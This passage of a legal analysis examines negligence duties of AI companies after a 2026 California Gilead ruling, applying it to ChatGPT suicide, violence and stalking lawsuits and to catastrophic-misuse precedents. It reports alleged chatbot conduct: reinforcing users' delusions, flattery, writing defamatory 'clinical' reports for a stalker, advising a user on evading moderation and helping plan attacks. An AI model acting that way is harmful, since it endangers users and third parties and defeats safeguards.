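The main difficulty is that nobody in these cases meant any harm. Cardozo asked what would happen in the usual course of events, and Greenman recovered because he was using the Shopsmith as its maker intended. Ruggles would have had a much harder case if someone had bought a correctly labelled jar of belladonna and used it to poison Mary Thomas.

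## Whether the duty goes beyond selling a non-defective product

MacPherson and Greenman both involved defective products, a car with a bad wheel and a lathe with bad screws. In 2026 the California Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer can be liable for carelessness when a product that was not defective injures someone. Its decision matters for AI because some of the things people most want from AI companies, such as waiting before a release or spending more on safety, are not features of any product.

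### Two HIV drugs

Gilead Sciences sells drugs based on tenofovir, a compound that stops HIV from reproducing. In October 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first version, TDF. Gilead was already studying a second, TAF, and soon compared the two in a 14-day trial with 20 patients on TAF and 10 on TDF. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

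About 24,000 patients sued Gilead. They said the early research had shown the company that TAF worked as well as TDF with less risk to the kidneys, bones and teeth, and that it could have sold TAF as early as 2006. They alleged that Gilead held TAF back to profit from one drug and then the other. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer, and said a clearly better drug would have earned it an extra $1 billion.

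The patients conceded that TDF was not defective. They relied instead on section 1714, California's general duty of reasonable care, and argued that Gilead had breached it by delaying the safer drug. In January 2024 the state Court of Appeal agreed that a company owes this duty once it has invented a drug it knows is safer and equally effective.

Gilead's case had not gone to trial when the company persuaded the Court of Appeal to review a San Francisco judge's refusal to end the suit. OpenAI could try the same route if Judge Schulman rules against it, so the ChatGPT cases could produce binding law without a verdict. That would take time, though. The Supreme Court accepted Gilead's case in May 2024 and heard argument two years later, according to law firm GMSR's case summary, *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*.

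### What the court held and what it only suggested

The Supreme Court reversed on August 3, 2026, by six votes to one. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Joshua Groban (2026) wrote for five justices that a company deciding if and when to bring out a possibly safer drug owes no duty of care to the people taking its existing one, provided the existing drug is not defective. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that a manufacturer might owe more than defect-free products, but held that the seven Rowland factors justified an exemption from any such duty.

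Groban reasoned that until large trials have shown whether a drug is safer, a company cannot foresee that delaying it will cause harm. Even then, a patient would benefit only if the FDA approved the drug and a doctor prescribed it, and fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. He also thought that if a duty exposed companies to lawsuits over promising early results, they might stop testing backup drugs or hold back a good drug until they had tested every alternative.

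Groban wrote that earlier decisions define a manufacturer's duty as designing, making and marketing products without defects, and that this precedent "lends support" to Gilead's view that it owes nothing more. He had "substantial doubt" that California law recognises the wider duty. But these statements are not holdings, and he expressly left open whether a plaintiff must always prove a defect.

California Courts Newsroom's *Gilead wins key ruling in suit over AIDS medication side effects* (2026) missed this distinction when it reported as the ruling that "a manufacturer cannot be held liable for injuries caused by a nondefective product". Groban had used those words to describe Gilead's position. The law firm Reed Smith welcomed the decision, but its *No Duty to Innovate* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that substantial doubt may not be a definitive holding but advises lower courts to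 heed it. Most California trial judges will probably follow that advice.

Groban worried mainly that the patients' theory had no limiting principle. The Court of Appeal had tried to limit it to drugs that a company had invented and knew to be safer. Groban asked whether a company invents a drug when it conceives of the compound, makes it in a laboratory or tests it on people, and he did not accept that a two-week trial of 30 patients could establish that a company knew its drug was safer. He also saw no reason why the theory would apply only to drugs. A car maker whose cars passed every test for defects might still be sued for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner. The court did not decide whether manufacturers in other industries owe such a duty.

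### The separate opinions

Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero agreed with Groban only on the result. She would have held that anyone injured by using a product must prove a defect, whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. In her reading, section 1714 alone never made manufacturers liable for product injuries. Judges developed product law as an interpretation of that section, partly by adopting MacPherson's rule in 1934. Plaintiffs who reject product law, she wrote, are left with "no cause of action at all". She also criticised the majority for creating uncertainty in other industries.

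Guerrero's historical argument assumes that privity was once the general rule, but Lahav's count of nineteenth-century cases casts some doubt on that. This does not affect the 1971 and 2001 decisions that Guerrero relied on most, in which the court treated a defect as a required element of negligence claims against manufacturers.

Justice Leondra Kruger signed the majority opinion and also wrote separately, joined by Justices Corrigan and Desautels. She shared Guerrero's scepticism but was willing to assume that "some conceivable theory of negligence" might exist for non-defective products. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) counts four justices sympathetic to a defect requirement and calls the open question "more technical than practical". The firm represented trade groups that supported Gilead, including the Consumer Technology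 Association. The count is right but includes Desautels, who was sitting temporarily and whose permanent seat is on the First Appellate District, the court that will review the ChatGPT cases.

Justice Kelli Evans argued in dissent that a company seeking an exemption must justify it, so the patients did not need to supply a limiting principle. In her view, a duty would only have let a jury decide whether Gilead had acted reasonably, as juries already do in complicated malpractice and asbestos cases. She found Gilead's conduct blameworthy because its patents left patients with no alternative. Gilead had earned more than $100 billion from tenofovir drugs by 2021. At the end of 2003 it had over $700 million in cash and securities, and it estimated in its own documents that getting TAF approved would cost another $82 million.

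Evans also objected that the majority's rule seems to protect a company even after it has completed large trials. She has a point, because Groban stated the rule without mentioning any stage of testing, while his argument about foreseeability depends on the stage. Gibson Dunn agrees that the court did not squarely resolve cases involving a finished or approved alternative. The majority's best reply to Evans was that neither she nor the patients had found a decision anywhere that imposed this kind of liability.

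### Which claims against AI companies survive

The main ChatGPT claims are fairly safe from the Gilead decision. The Raines' negligence claims already allege defects, and their complaint does not concede that GPT-4o was safe. Groban left such claims intact, and said patients could still try to prove that a drug was negligently designed by showing that the benefits of an available alternative outweighed the burden of adopting it. Plaintiffs can frame many complaints about AI this way, but some fit much better than others.

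**The company should have delayed the release.** Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, told TIME that OpenAI did "a week of testing instead of months of testing" on GPT-4o to beat Google. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a 34-year-old Californian, also alleges that OpenAI overruled its safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week.

These plaintiffs are better placed than the Gilead patients, who complained that a company had moved too slowly, because they say OpenAI moved too fast and their injuries came from the model it released. If more testing would have shown that GPT-4o encouraged suicidal users, their claim is that OpenAI sold a defective model, and the rushed testing is evidence of carelessness. A plaintiff who accepted that a model was not defective, but said the company should have waited until hospitals and banks were ready for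 it, would probably lose under Groban's reasoning.

The claim that the company should have spent more on safety research is the most vulnerable. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother's suit over her daughter's death, alleges that safety at OpenAI took "a backseat to shiny products". A jury could treat that as evidence of why a defect went uncorrected. If it were a separate claim, jurors would have to decide how much a company should have spent on research, the kind of second-guessing Groban objected to.

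His fear that liability would discourage testing also has some force for AI, since a lab that expects its safety findings to appear in court may prefer not to look for dangers. But ignorance would not protect the lab completely, because California manufacturers must warn of dangers they knew or had reason to know about.

OpenAI already had a safer model. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back within days because users protested, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*. In January 2026 the company was sued by the family of Austin Gordon, who was 40 and had become deeply attached to GPT-4o. Futurism reports that he had stopped using ChatGPT for several days around the time of the change.

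If GPT-5 was safer, its existence would help prove that GPT-4o had a design defect. OpenAI could answer that many users preferred GPT-4o, just as some patients prefer TDF. That preference is poor evidence of a benefit if it comes from users' attachment to the model, and the family says that attachment is part of what was wrong with it.

The harder case would be a safer model that a lab had built but not released or widely tested, which is close to TAF's position in 2004. The lab would argue that it could not have known the model was safer. But Groban's argument depended partly on the FDA, and when a lab can release a model without a regulator's approval, there are fewer uncertain steps between its decision and the injury.

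Victims of catastrophic misuse would have to make the same distinctions. They could argue that a missing weapons filter was a defect. But to argue that the company should never have released so capable a model, they would have to show that its total risks exceeded its total benefits, which would be very hard for a model that millions of people find useful.

### If a chatbot is a service

The precedents behind Groban's doubts concern manufacturers and their products. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a service, OpenAI will have a weaker argument that negligence claims against it require a defect. The company could still ask for an exemption under the Rowland factors.

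When Judge Kuhl dismissed the product claims in the social media cases, she wrote that negligence was "better suited to providing legal regulation of this new technology", according to SCOCAblog. Groban preferred defect tests because they give juries more definite rules than a general standard of reasonableness. A jury found Meta and YouTube negligent four months before the Gilead decision, so Meta can now argue on appeal that a company without a defective product owed the plaintiff no duty.

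MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026) reports that about two weeks after the Gilead decision, Kuhl let negligence claims over Meta's design features continue. She relied on expert evidence that the platforms cause the alleged harms, so her ruling is weak evidence of how judges will apply Gilead to software.

### The company as an ordinary actor

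Groban described the case as one about a manufacturer's duty to prevent "harm arising from the use of its products". Manufacturers also do things other than sell products. If a Gilead van hit a cyclist, the cyclist would not have to prove that a drug or the van was defective. Gilead would owe the same reasonable care as any other road user.

In Kesner v. Superior Court (2016), which Evans cited, one of the defendants made brake parts containing asbestos. The plaintiff said he had breathed in fibres that his uncle carried home from the factory on his clothes. He had not been hurt by using the brakes. The California Supreme Court held that employers must take reasonable care to protect members of their workers' households from that danger. That duty did not depend on whether the brakes were defective.

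An AI company also runs experiments and guards against theft. A stranger injured by carelessness in that work, for example in an internal testing accident, could rely on section 1714 directly, because the injury would not come from a customer's use of a product.

Judges have also limited this ordinary duty. In Parsons v. Crown Disposal (1997), a rider sued after a garbage truck frightened his horse. The court applied an old rule that people who run noisy machines in the normal way are not liable for startling horses. Guerrero cited the case to argue that specific precedents override section 1714, but no similar line of decisions protects companies that run AI systems.

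A victim who was never a company's customer may still have to prove that its product was defective. In Merrill v. Navegar (2001), victims of a mass shooting in a San Francisco office building sued the gun's manufacturer for negligently selling such a weapon to the public. The California Supreme Court treated the suit as a product claim, even though the victims had never been the manufacturer's customers, and a state law on guns barred it. People injured by a pathogen that someone designed with a chatbot would probably also have to prove a defect, because their injuries would come from a customer's use of the product.

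Chatbots that run on a company's own servers are harder to classify. A pill leaves the manufacturer's control when the company sells it, but OpenAI was still operating ChatGPT when its monitoring system flagged Adam Raine's messages. His parents could argue that OpenAI ran its business carelessly by ignoring those alerts, regardless of any defect in the model. OpenAI would answer that monitoring is part of ChatGPT's design. The parents' argument seems stronger, since Groban's concerns about uncertain research hardly apply to a company that had specific warnings about one user. A company that publishes its model's weights is much more like Gilead, because it doesn't operate the copies other people run.

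## Duties to people whom a chatbot user harms

Some people who never used ChatGPT are also suing over alerts that OpenAI allegedly ignored. Others allege that the chatbot encouraged the person who attacked them or their relatives. OpenAI cannot argue against these plaintiffs, as it did against the Raines, that the injured person broke its terms of use. But someone else's crime was the immediate cause of each injury, and judges have long been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's violence.

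### The suits over killings and stalking

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025. According to the Daily Journal, he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Both estates are making nearly the same claims against OpenAI, Adams's in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding and Soelberg's in federal court. The main ruling so far, by Judge Seeborg in the federal case, was about procedure.

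In the Florida State University litigation, a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI answered in September that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360. Besides damages, Florida's attorney general wants a court order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

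The largest group of plaintiffs comes from Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two relatives at home, shot six people dead at the local school and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June after she described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She later opened a second account.

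Families sued OpenAI in California in April over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They say its systems had flagged the shooter for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The plaintiffs allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's government then also sued in California.

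OpenAI argues that British Columbia's courts should hear the Tumbler Ridge victims' cases because they concern the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If Judge Jacqueline Corley agrees, the suits will produce no American precedent on duty, and the plaintiffs may face a harder test. Canadian courts expect a plaintiff who proposes a new kind of duty to show a close enough relationship with the defendant. In Rankin's Garage v. J.J. (2018), Canada's Supreme Court found that a garage owed no duty to a teenager hurt in a car that his friend had stolen from its unlocked lot, because the evidence did not show that the garage should have foreseen an injury.

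The last of these plaintiffs, who uses the name Jane Doe, asked OpenAI for help before she sued. The Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC filed her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). She alleges that GPT-4o convinced her ex-boyfriend that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. She also alleges that it wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of a clinical assessment, and that he sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%.

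On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed the user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal. A day later it apologised to him and restored his access. Doe reported him to OpenAI by name in November. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. Death threats followed, and in January police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

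Doe sued that week. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). An emergency order like this does not decide whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty of care. Doe doesn't have the chat logs, so much of her version of events comes from emails the user copied her on.

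### Encouraging an attacker and failing to report one

In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), the California Supreme Court distinguished defendants who create a risk from bystanders to harm done by a third party. A defendant who did not add to the danger owes a duty only if it has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT's replies fed the delusion that led to her death, so it can argue that ChatGPT increased the danger. OpenAI might cite Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit found that a social website owed no duty to a user who died from drugs he bought through it. But that site only passed messages between users, while ChatGPT wrote the replies that Soelberg read.

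The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely more on OpenAI's silence, though *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on evading OpenAI's moderation and on 3D-printing a gun. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures come from a court filing unsealed in December 2026, as summarised in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If they are right, it will be hard to show that ChatGPT generally encouraged her. But the refusals are also evidence that OpenAI's system repeatedly recognised dangerous requests from one person, which helps the plaintiffs prove what the company knew.

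### Tarasoff and its limits

Plaintiffs who can't show that ChatGPT made an attacker more dangerous need to show a special relationship, and the leading case is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, thought he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her.

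The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to people the patient might hurt. Once a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, for example by warning them. The court said confidentiality "ends where the public peril begins", so this duty can sometimes override it.

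The court did not impose the same duty on the campus police. They knew about the threat and had briefly detained Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. Knowing about the danger was not enough to create a duty, which is a serious problem for any plaintiff whose whole case is that OpenAI knew of a danger and did not warn anyone.

California later narrowed the Tarasoff duty. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a boy within a day. The state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn the police or local parents because he had not identified a particular victim. A 1985 statute now limits therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. If a court applied the original Tarasoff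 standard to OpenAI, the company would have a broader duty than a California therapist has today.

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that only permit it and four that recognise no such duty. Florida precedent is a problem for the university shooting victims, because a state appeals court refused in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists. Florida lawmakers have since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police, but that law does not mention software companies. The Florida plaintiffs would do better to argue that ChatGPT increased the danger.

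### Whether a chatbot company resembles a therapist

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that it owes the special duty of a psychotherapist. Its argument is reasonable, because a therapist accepts a patient and uses professional training to assess that person, while OpenAI opens accounts for strangers who may want help with a spreadsheet. But OpenAI can record every word of a conversation and cut off access at once, so in some ways it has more control than a therapist who sees a patient for an hour a week.

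Lior, a law professor, argues that a duty to protect would be easier to justify for AI companies in one respect, because their users have weaker expectations of confidentiality. Lior also cautions that even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, that violent talk is common online, and that many users who talk about violence name no target. Doe's case is unusual because OpenAI could identify her, since she had written to the company herself.

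False alarms are a much bigger problem for chatbot companies than for therapists because chatbots have far more users than therapists have patients. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning to kill someone. Software that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would flag 450 planners and about 50,000 harmless people. If human reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless people but also mistakenly cleared a fifth of the planners, the company would report 360 planners and about 500 harmless people to the police. If the reviewers cleared only 90% of the harmless people, the company would report about 5,000 of them, and more than nine in ten reports would be wrong.

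A workable duty depends on careful human review, which OpenAI may not have been able to provide. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review. A court could treat that as a reason to reject the duty or as evidence that OpenAI should have hired more reviewers.

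The other main objection is privacy, since a broad duty could push companies to watch users more closely and hand sensitive conversations to governments. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, restricts what some providers may disclose, but it lets them alert the authorities to an emergency that threatens someone's life. When Corley refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, she was not persuaded that the act covers ChatGPT. She also noted that no agency or person in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the conversations.

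Lior suggests starting with a narrow duty for conversations that automated systems have flagged, and considers Tumbler Ridge fairly straightforward because people at OpenAI had reviewed the flagged material. That seems the most defensible version of the duty, but a company could avoid it by not monitoring conversations. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. But the duty would hardly affect a company that publishes its model's weights, because even a responsible one does not see users' conversations.

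### Negligent entrustment

Doe's first claim, negligent entrustment, does not require a special relationship. It makes people liable if they supply something to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it to hurt others. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The car need not be defective, so the claim could also avoid the dispute in the Gilead case over whether negligence requires a defective product.

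The closest precedent to Doe's situation may be Delana v. CED Sales (2016). A Missouri mother called a gun shop, said her daughter was severely mentally ill, and begged it not to sell the daughter a gun. The shop sold her one anyway, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's Supreme Court let the mother's negligent entrustment claim proceed. Like the mother, Doe gave the company a name and asked it to act.

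OpenAI could argue that a chatbot account is not a dangerous object like a gun, and that it restored the account because it had concluded that the ban was a mistake. The weapons flag is also a poor match for Doe's injuries, since it suggested a danger of mass violence and she suffered stalking. Her case is stronger for the period after her November report, which described exactly what the user was doing to her. Even then, her losses are mostly emotional and reputational, which negligence law seldom covers.

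A win for Doe would help other victims whose attackers OpenAI had already identified as dangerous. It would do little for people attacked by users OpenAI had not flagged, because the claim depends on what the supplier knew, or should have known, about the individual user.

### When a user's crime breaks the chain

Even if OpenAI owed a duty, it could argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Courts once treated most deliberate crimes this way. They now consider mainly whether the crime was foreseeable. If a defendant's conduct was careless because it made the crime likely, the crime does not excuse the defendant. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable for a burglar's assault.

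Liability for a third party's misuse of property depends heavily on how dangerous the property is, as two California Supreme Court decisions show. In Richards v. Stanley (1954), a woman left her car unlocked with the key in it, and a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. The court held that she owed the motorcyclist no duty. A year later, in Richardson v. Ham, it upheld liability after young men started an unlocked bulldozer, could not stop it and left it to crash through a house. The court reasoned that the owners should have foreseen that a bulldozer would attract meddlers who could not control it. OpenAI will compare ChatGPT to the car, and a plaintiff whose attacker used a more dangerous capability, such as help with weapons, will compare it to the bulldozer.

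The foreseeability test may be easier for a stranger harmed by a user to satisfy than the rule in suicide cases, which can protect a careless defendant if the person who died could have resisted the impulse. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar because of gun violence, so it would have difficulty arguing that a shooting was unforeseeable. OpenAI says it could not see the Florida gunman's plans, but his victims could reply that some attacks are foreseeable among so many users.

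The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may have more trouble with factual cause, because they must show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later. Tarasoff is a discouraging example, since the therapist did alert the police and they let Poddar go. OpenAI also says that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about a new version and said she would switch to other AI tools.

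Plaintiffs who win might still collect little from the chatbot company. In Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the fault for a parking-lot assault to the attacker and 20% to the bar, which had failed to provide security. The California Court of Appeal held that the bar owed only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

### What Judge Seeborg's ruling implies

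In March 2026, OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss the Soelberg estate's suit or pause it in favour of the Adams case. It invoked the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court give way to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on April 13. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his order, in which he expressed "substantial doubt" that the Adams case would resolve the estate's suit. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged the violence that killed Adams was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged the self-harm that killed her son. A failure-to-warn claim depends on the risk that a company knew or should have known about, and Seeborg wrote that this "may not be the same risk" in the two deaths.

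Seeborg was deciding only whether two cases overlapped, and a doubt was enough for him to keep the one before him, so his order has almost no value as precedent on liability. But his point about warnings is sound. If a jury found that OpenAI should have warned users about suicide, Adams's estate would still have to prove that the company should have foreseen attacks on other people. The warning would also have to reach different people, since a message on Soelberg's screen would not have reached his mother.

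Design claims should extend more easily to people whom a user harms. Both estates blame the chatbot's flattery and memory, and the same safer design might have saved both people. Evidence that those features endanger others would add to the risks a jury weighs against the benefits.

A ruling on duty could extend further still, depending on how the court described the conduct. A duty of reasonable care in running a chatbot that reinforces delusions would cover both deaths in Greenwich, while a duty not to encourage suicidal users would cover only Soelberg's. Either description would help the suicide families, so their lawyers have little reason to care which one an appeals court chooses, but the choice could decide whether Adams's estate and the shooting victims can use the decision.

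Later victims of the same kind of harm should find it easier to prove that the company knew of the risk. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. By then OpenAI had faced suits over Greenwich, Florida State and Tumbler Ridge, so it could hardly claim that it had never heard of users turning violent. The first victims of a new kind of harm, such as a mass-casualty attack, would have no earlier suits to cite and would have to prove what the company knew from its own tests and forecasts.

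## Criminal misuse of AI models on a catastrophic scale

No court has ruled on a mass attack planned with an AI model, but American judges have ruled in several suits over ordinary products that terrorists or gunmen used to kill. Two groups of fertilizer makers won their cases, while the airlines and Boeing failed to get the September 11 suits dismissed. A court hearing a case about an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack would probably start with these rulings.

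### The fertilizer makers

In April 1995, a bomb made with fertilizer destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, the alleged maker of the fertilizer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), Judge David Russell of the federal trial court in Oklahoma dismissed their suit. Under Oklahoma law, a crime is a superseding cause if it was independent of the defendant's conduct, enough by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell found that the bombing met all three conditions.

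The plaintiffs alleged that ICI had been warned at an industry symposium that its employees attended in the early 1970s. A speaker there had asked to what extent malicious people could make big explosions with ordinary fertilizer. Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen a fertilizer bomb somewhere in the United States, but he thought that was too general. The usual buyer was a farmer, and the bombers had allegedly bought their supply from a farm cooperative in Kansas. He thought the fertilizer made the crime easier but did not prompt it. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in 1998.

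The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, sued three fertilizer companies over the 1993 bombing that killed six people there. It had good evidence that a safer product was feasible. A 1968 patent described a cheap additive that kept one of the fertilizers from detonating, and anyone could use the method free of charge from 1985. Several European countries had already restricted such fertilizers.

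The Port Authority still lost. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that the companies owed it no duty. The fertilizer was harmless until the bombers combined it with other chemicals, and the court held that the maker of a harmless raw material does not have to stop buyers from turning it into something dangerous. It also held that manufacturers have no duty to prevent a crime "entirely foreign" to a product's purpose.

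Judge William Hoeveler agreed, but warned that both fertilizer decisions rested largely on the unforeseeability of the crime, which he called "a slender and temporal reed". He thought that experience, and a failure to use available safeguards, might in time create new duties.

### The airlines and Boeing

About seventy people who were injured or had lost relatives on September 11, 2001 chose to sue instead of applying to a compensation fund that Congress had set up. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused to dismiss their main claims.

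The airlines admitted that they owed care to their passengers and crew, but denied owing it to people on the ground. They argued that no terrorist had ever used a hijacked plane to destroy a building, and that the potential liability was limitless. Hellerstein replied that a company need not foresee exactly how harm will happen. Airlines screened passengers because of the risk of hijacking, and a hijacked plane might well crash and kill people below. There were many victims, but they formed a definite group who had suffered physical injury or property damage. Congress had also capped the defendants' liability at the limits of their insurance.

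The claims against Boeing concerned cockpit doors that hijackers could force open. Boeing argued that it had designed the doors for other users. Hellerstein answered that a locked door is meant for the people who want it kept shut, and that under Boeing's theory no maker of doors and locks could ever be liable for a break-in. He dismissed the strict-liability claims over the Pentagon crash, because Virginia does not recognise strict product liability, but let the negligent-design claims proceed.

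Hellerstein was a trial judge assuming the plaintiffs' allegations to be true, and no jury ever decided whether the airlines had been careless. He later limited the airlines' duty, ruling in 2012 that United owed none to the plaintiffs suing over Tower 7, a nearby building that collapsed after debris from one of the twin towers hit it, according to Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7*. The plane that had hit that tower belonged to American Airlines.

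### The gun makers

In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court ruled against shooting victims who said that gun manufacturers had marketed and distributed handguns carelessly. The court found the connection between manufacturers and victims too remote, because a gun passed through distributors, shops, legal buyers and illegal owners before anyone fired it at a victim.

AI companies are likely to cite Merrill v. Navegar, the suit over the San Francisco office shooting, because it is a California case. A state appeals court held that Navegar owed the public a duty not to increase the risk beyond what guns already pose. The California Supreme Court reversed under a state gun law, without deciding whether Navegar would otherwise have owed a duty, and the legislature repealed that law the next year. The ruling therefore gives AI companies little help in arguing that they owe no duty.

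### Why some defendants won

Foreseeability does not explain these results well. Terrorists had been making bombs from fertilizer for decades before 1993, yet the Third Circuit held that the World Trade Center bombing was not reasonably foreseeable. Hellerstein thought a jury could find the danger of the September 11 attacks foreseeable, even though nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into an office tower before. The judges described the hazards at different levels of detail. The airlines might have won if Hellerstein had defined the hazard as a suicide attack on a skyscraper.

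The defendant's connection to a safeguard explains more of the difference between these cases. The airlines decided who boarded, and Boeing made the door that was supposed to keep intruders out of the cockpit. The fertilizer companies and gun makers sold ordinary goods and had no role in the safeguards that protected victims from criminals. Hellerstein relied on much the same distinction when he wrote that fertilizer makers had no control over who bought and altered their product.

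State law matters too. The Third Circuit applied New York and New Jersey law, under which judges ask whether fairness and public policy justify recognising a duty. California judges start by presuming a duty, so the fertilizer companies might have found it harder to win there.

### How a general-purpose model compares

A company that runs its own AI model checks what users ask for, blocks some requests and closes some accounts. In this respect it is more like an airline than a fertilizer company. But airlines had long accepted a duty to screen passengers, and AI companies could argue that they screen users voluntarily and that courts should not punish them for it.

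**Foreseeability.** Victims would rely heavily on the companies' own risk reports. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's statement in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and its report in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. These reports are much better evidence than a speaker's question at a fertilizer symposium, because they describe what a company found when it tested its own product.

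Under New Jersey law, a danger counts only if companies could reasonably have anticipated it from general experience in the industry, so it is not enough that one manufacturer foresaw it. Similar warnings from several leading AI companies might meet this test, but judges may want actual incidents, which would be easier to find for cyberattacks. Ramakrishnan cites a report that a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data, but there is no public record of a successful act of bioterrorism carried out with an AI model's help.

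**Alteration.** A company sued over a pathogen would argue that its model supplied only information and that the attacker made the weapon, much as the bombers had turned harmless fertilizer into an explosive. Like the objection that a chatbot supplies only words, that argument gets weaker the more the model does for the attacker. The company would also struggle to argue that the misuse had nothing to do with the product's purpose, because general-purpose models are sold as help with almost anything, while fertilizer is sold for growing crops.

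If an attacker tricks a model into ignoring its weapons filter, the company might say that it never intended that use, which was roughly Boeing's argument about its doors. Hellerstein's answer works here as well, because a filter exists to stop people who want to get past it. The dispute would then be about how strong the filter should have been. A company that knew of a bypass and left it open for weeks would have a weak defense, but one whose well-tested filter failed against a new technique would have a good defense, since negligence law requires only reasonable care.

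Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Hellerstein's reply, that the victims were many but identifiable, would suit a cyberattack that injured hospital patients. It would be harder to apply to an epidemic because infections keep spreading, and a court might have no legislative cap on liability to reassure it.

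Congress created a victim compensation fund within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and most victims' families chose it over suing. They did not have to prove that anyone was at fault to receive money from the fund. Congress could do the same after an AI catastrophe, which might compensate victims faster but leave judges with few cases in which to decide what duty of care AI companies owe.

### Help that was available elsewhere

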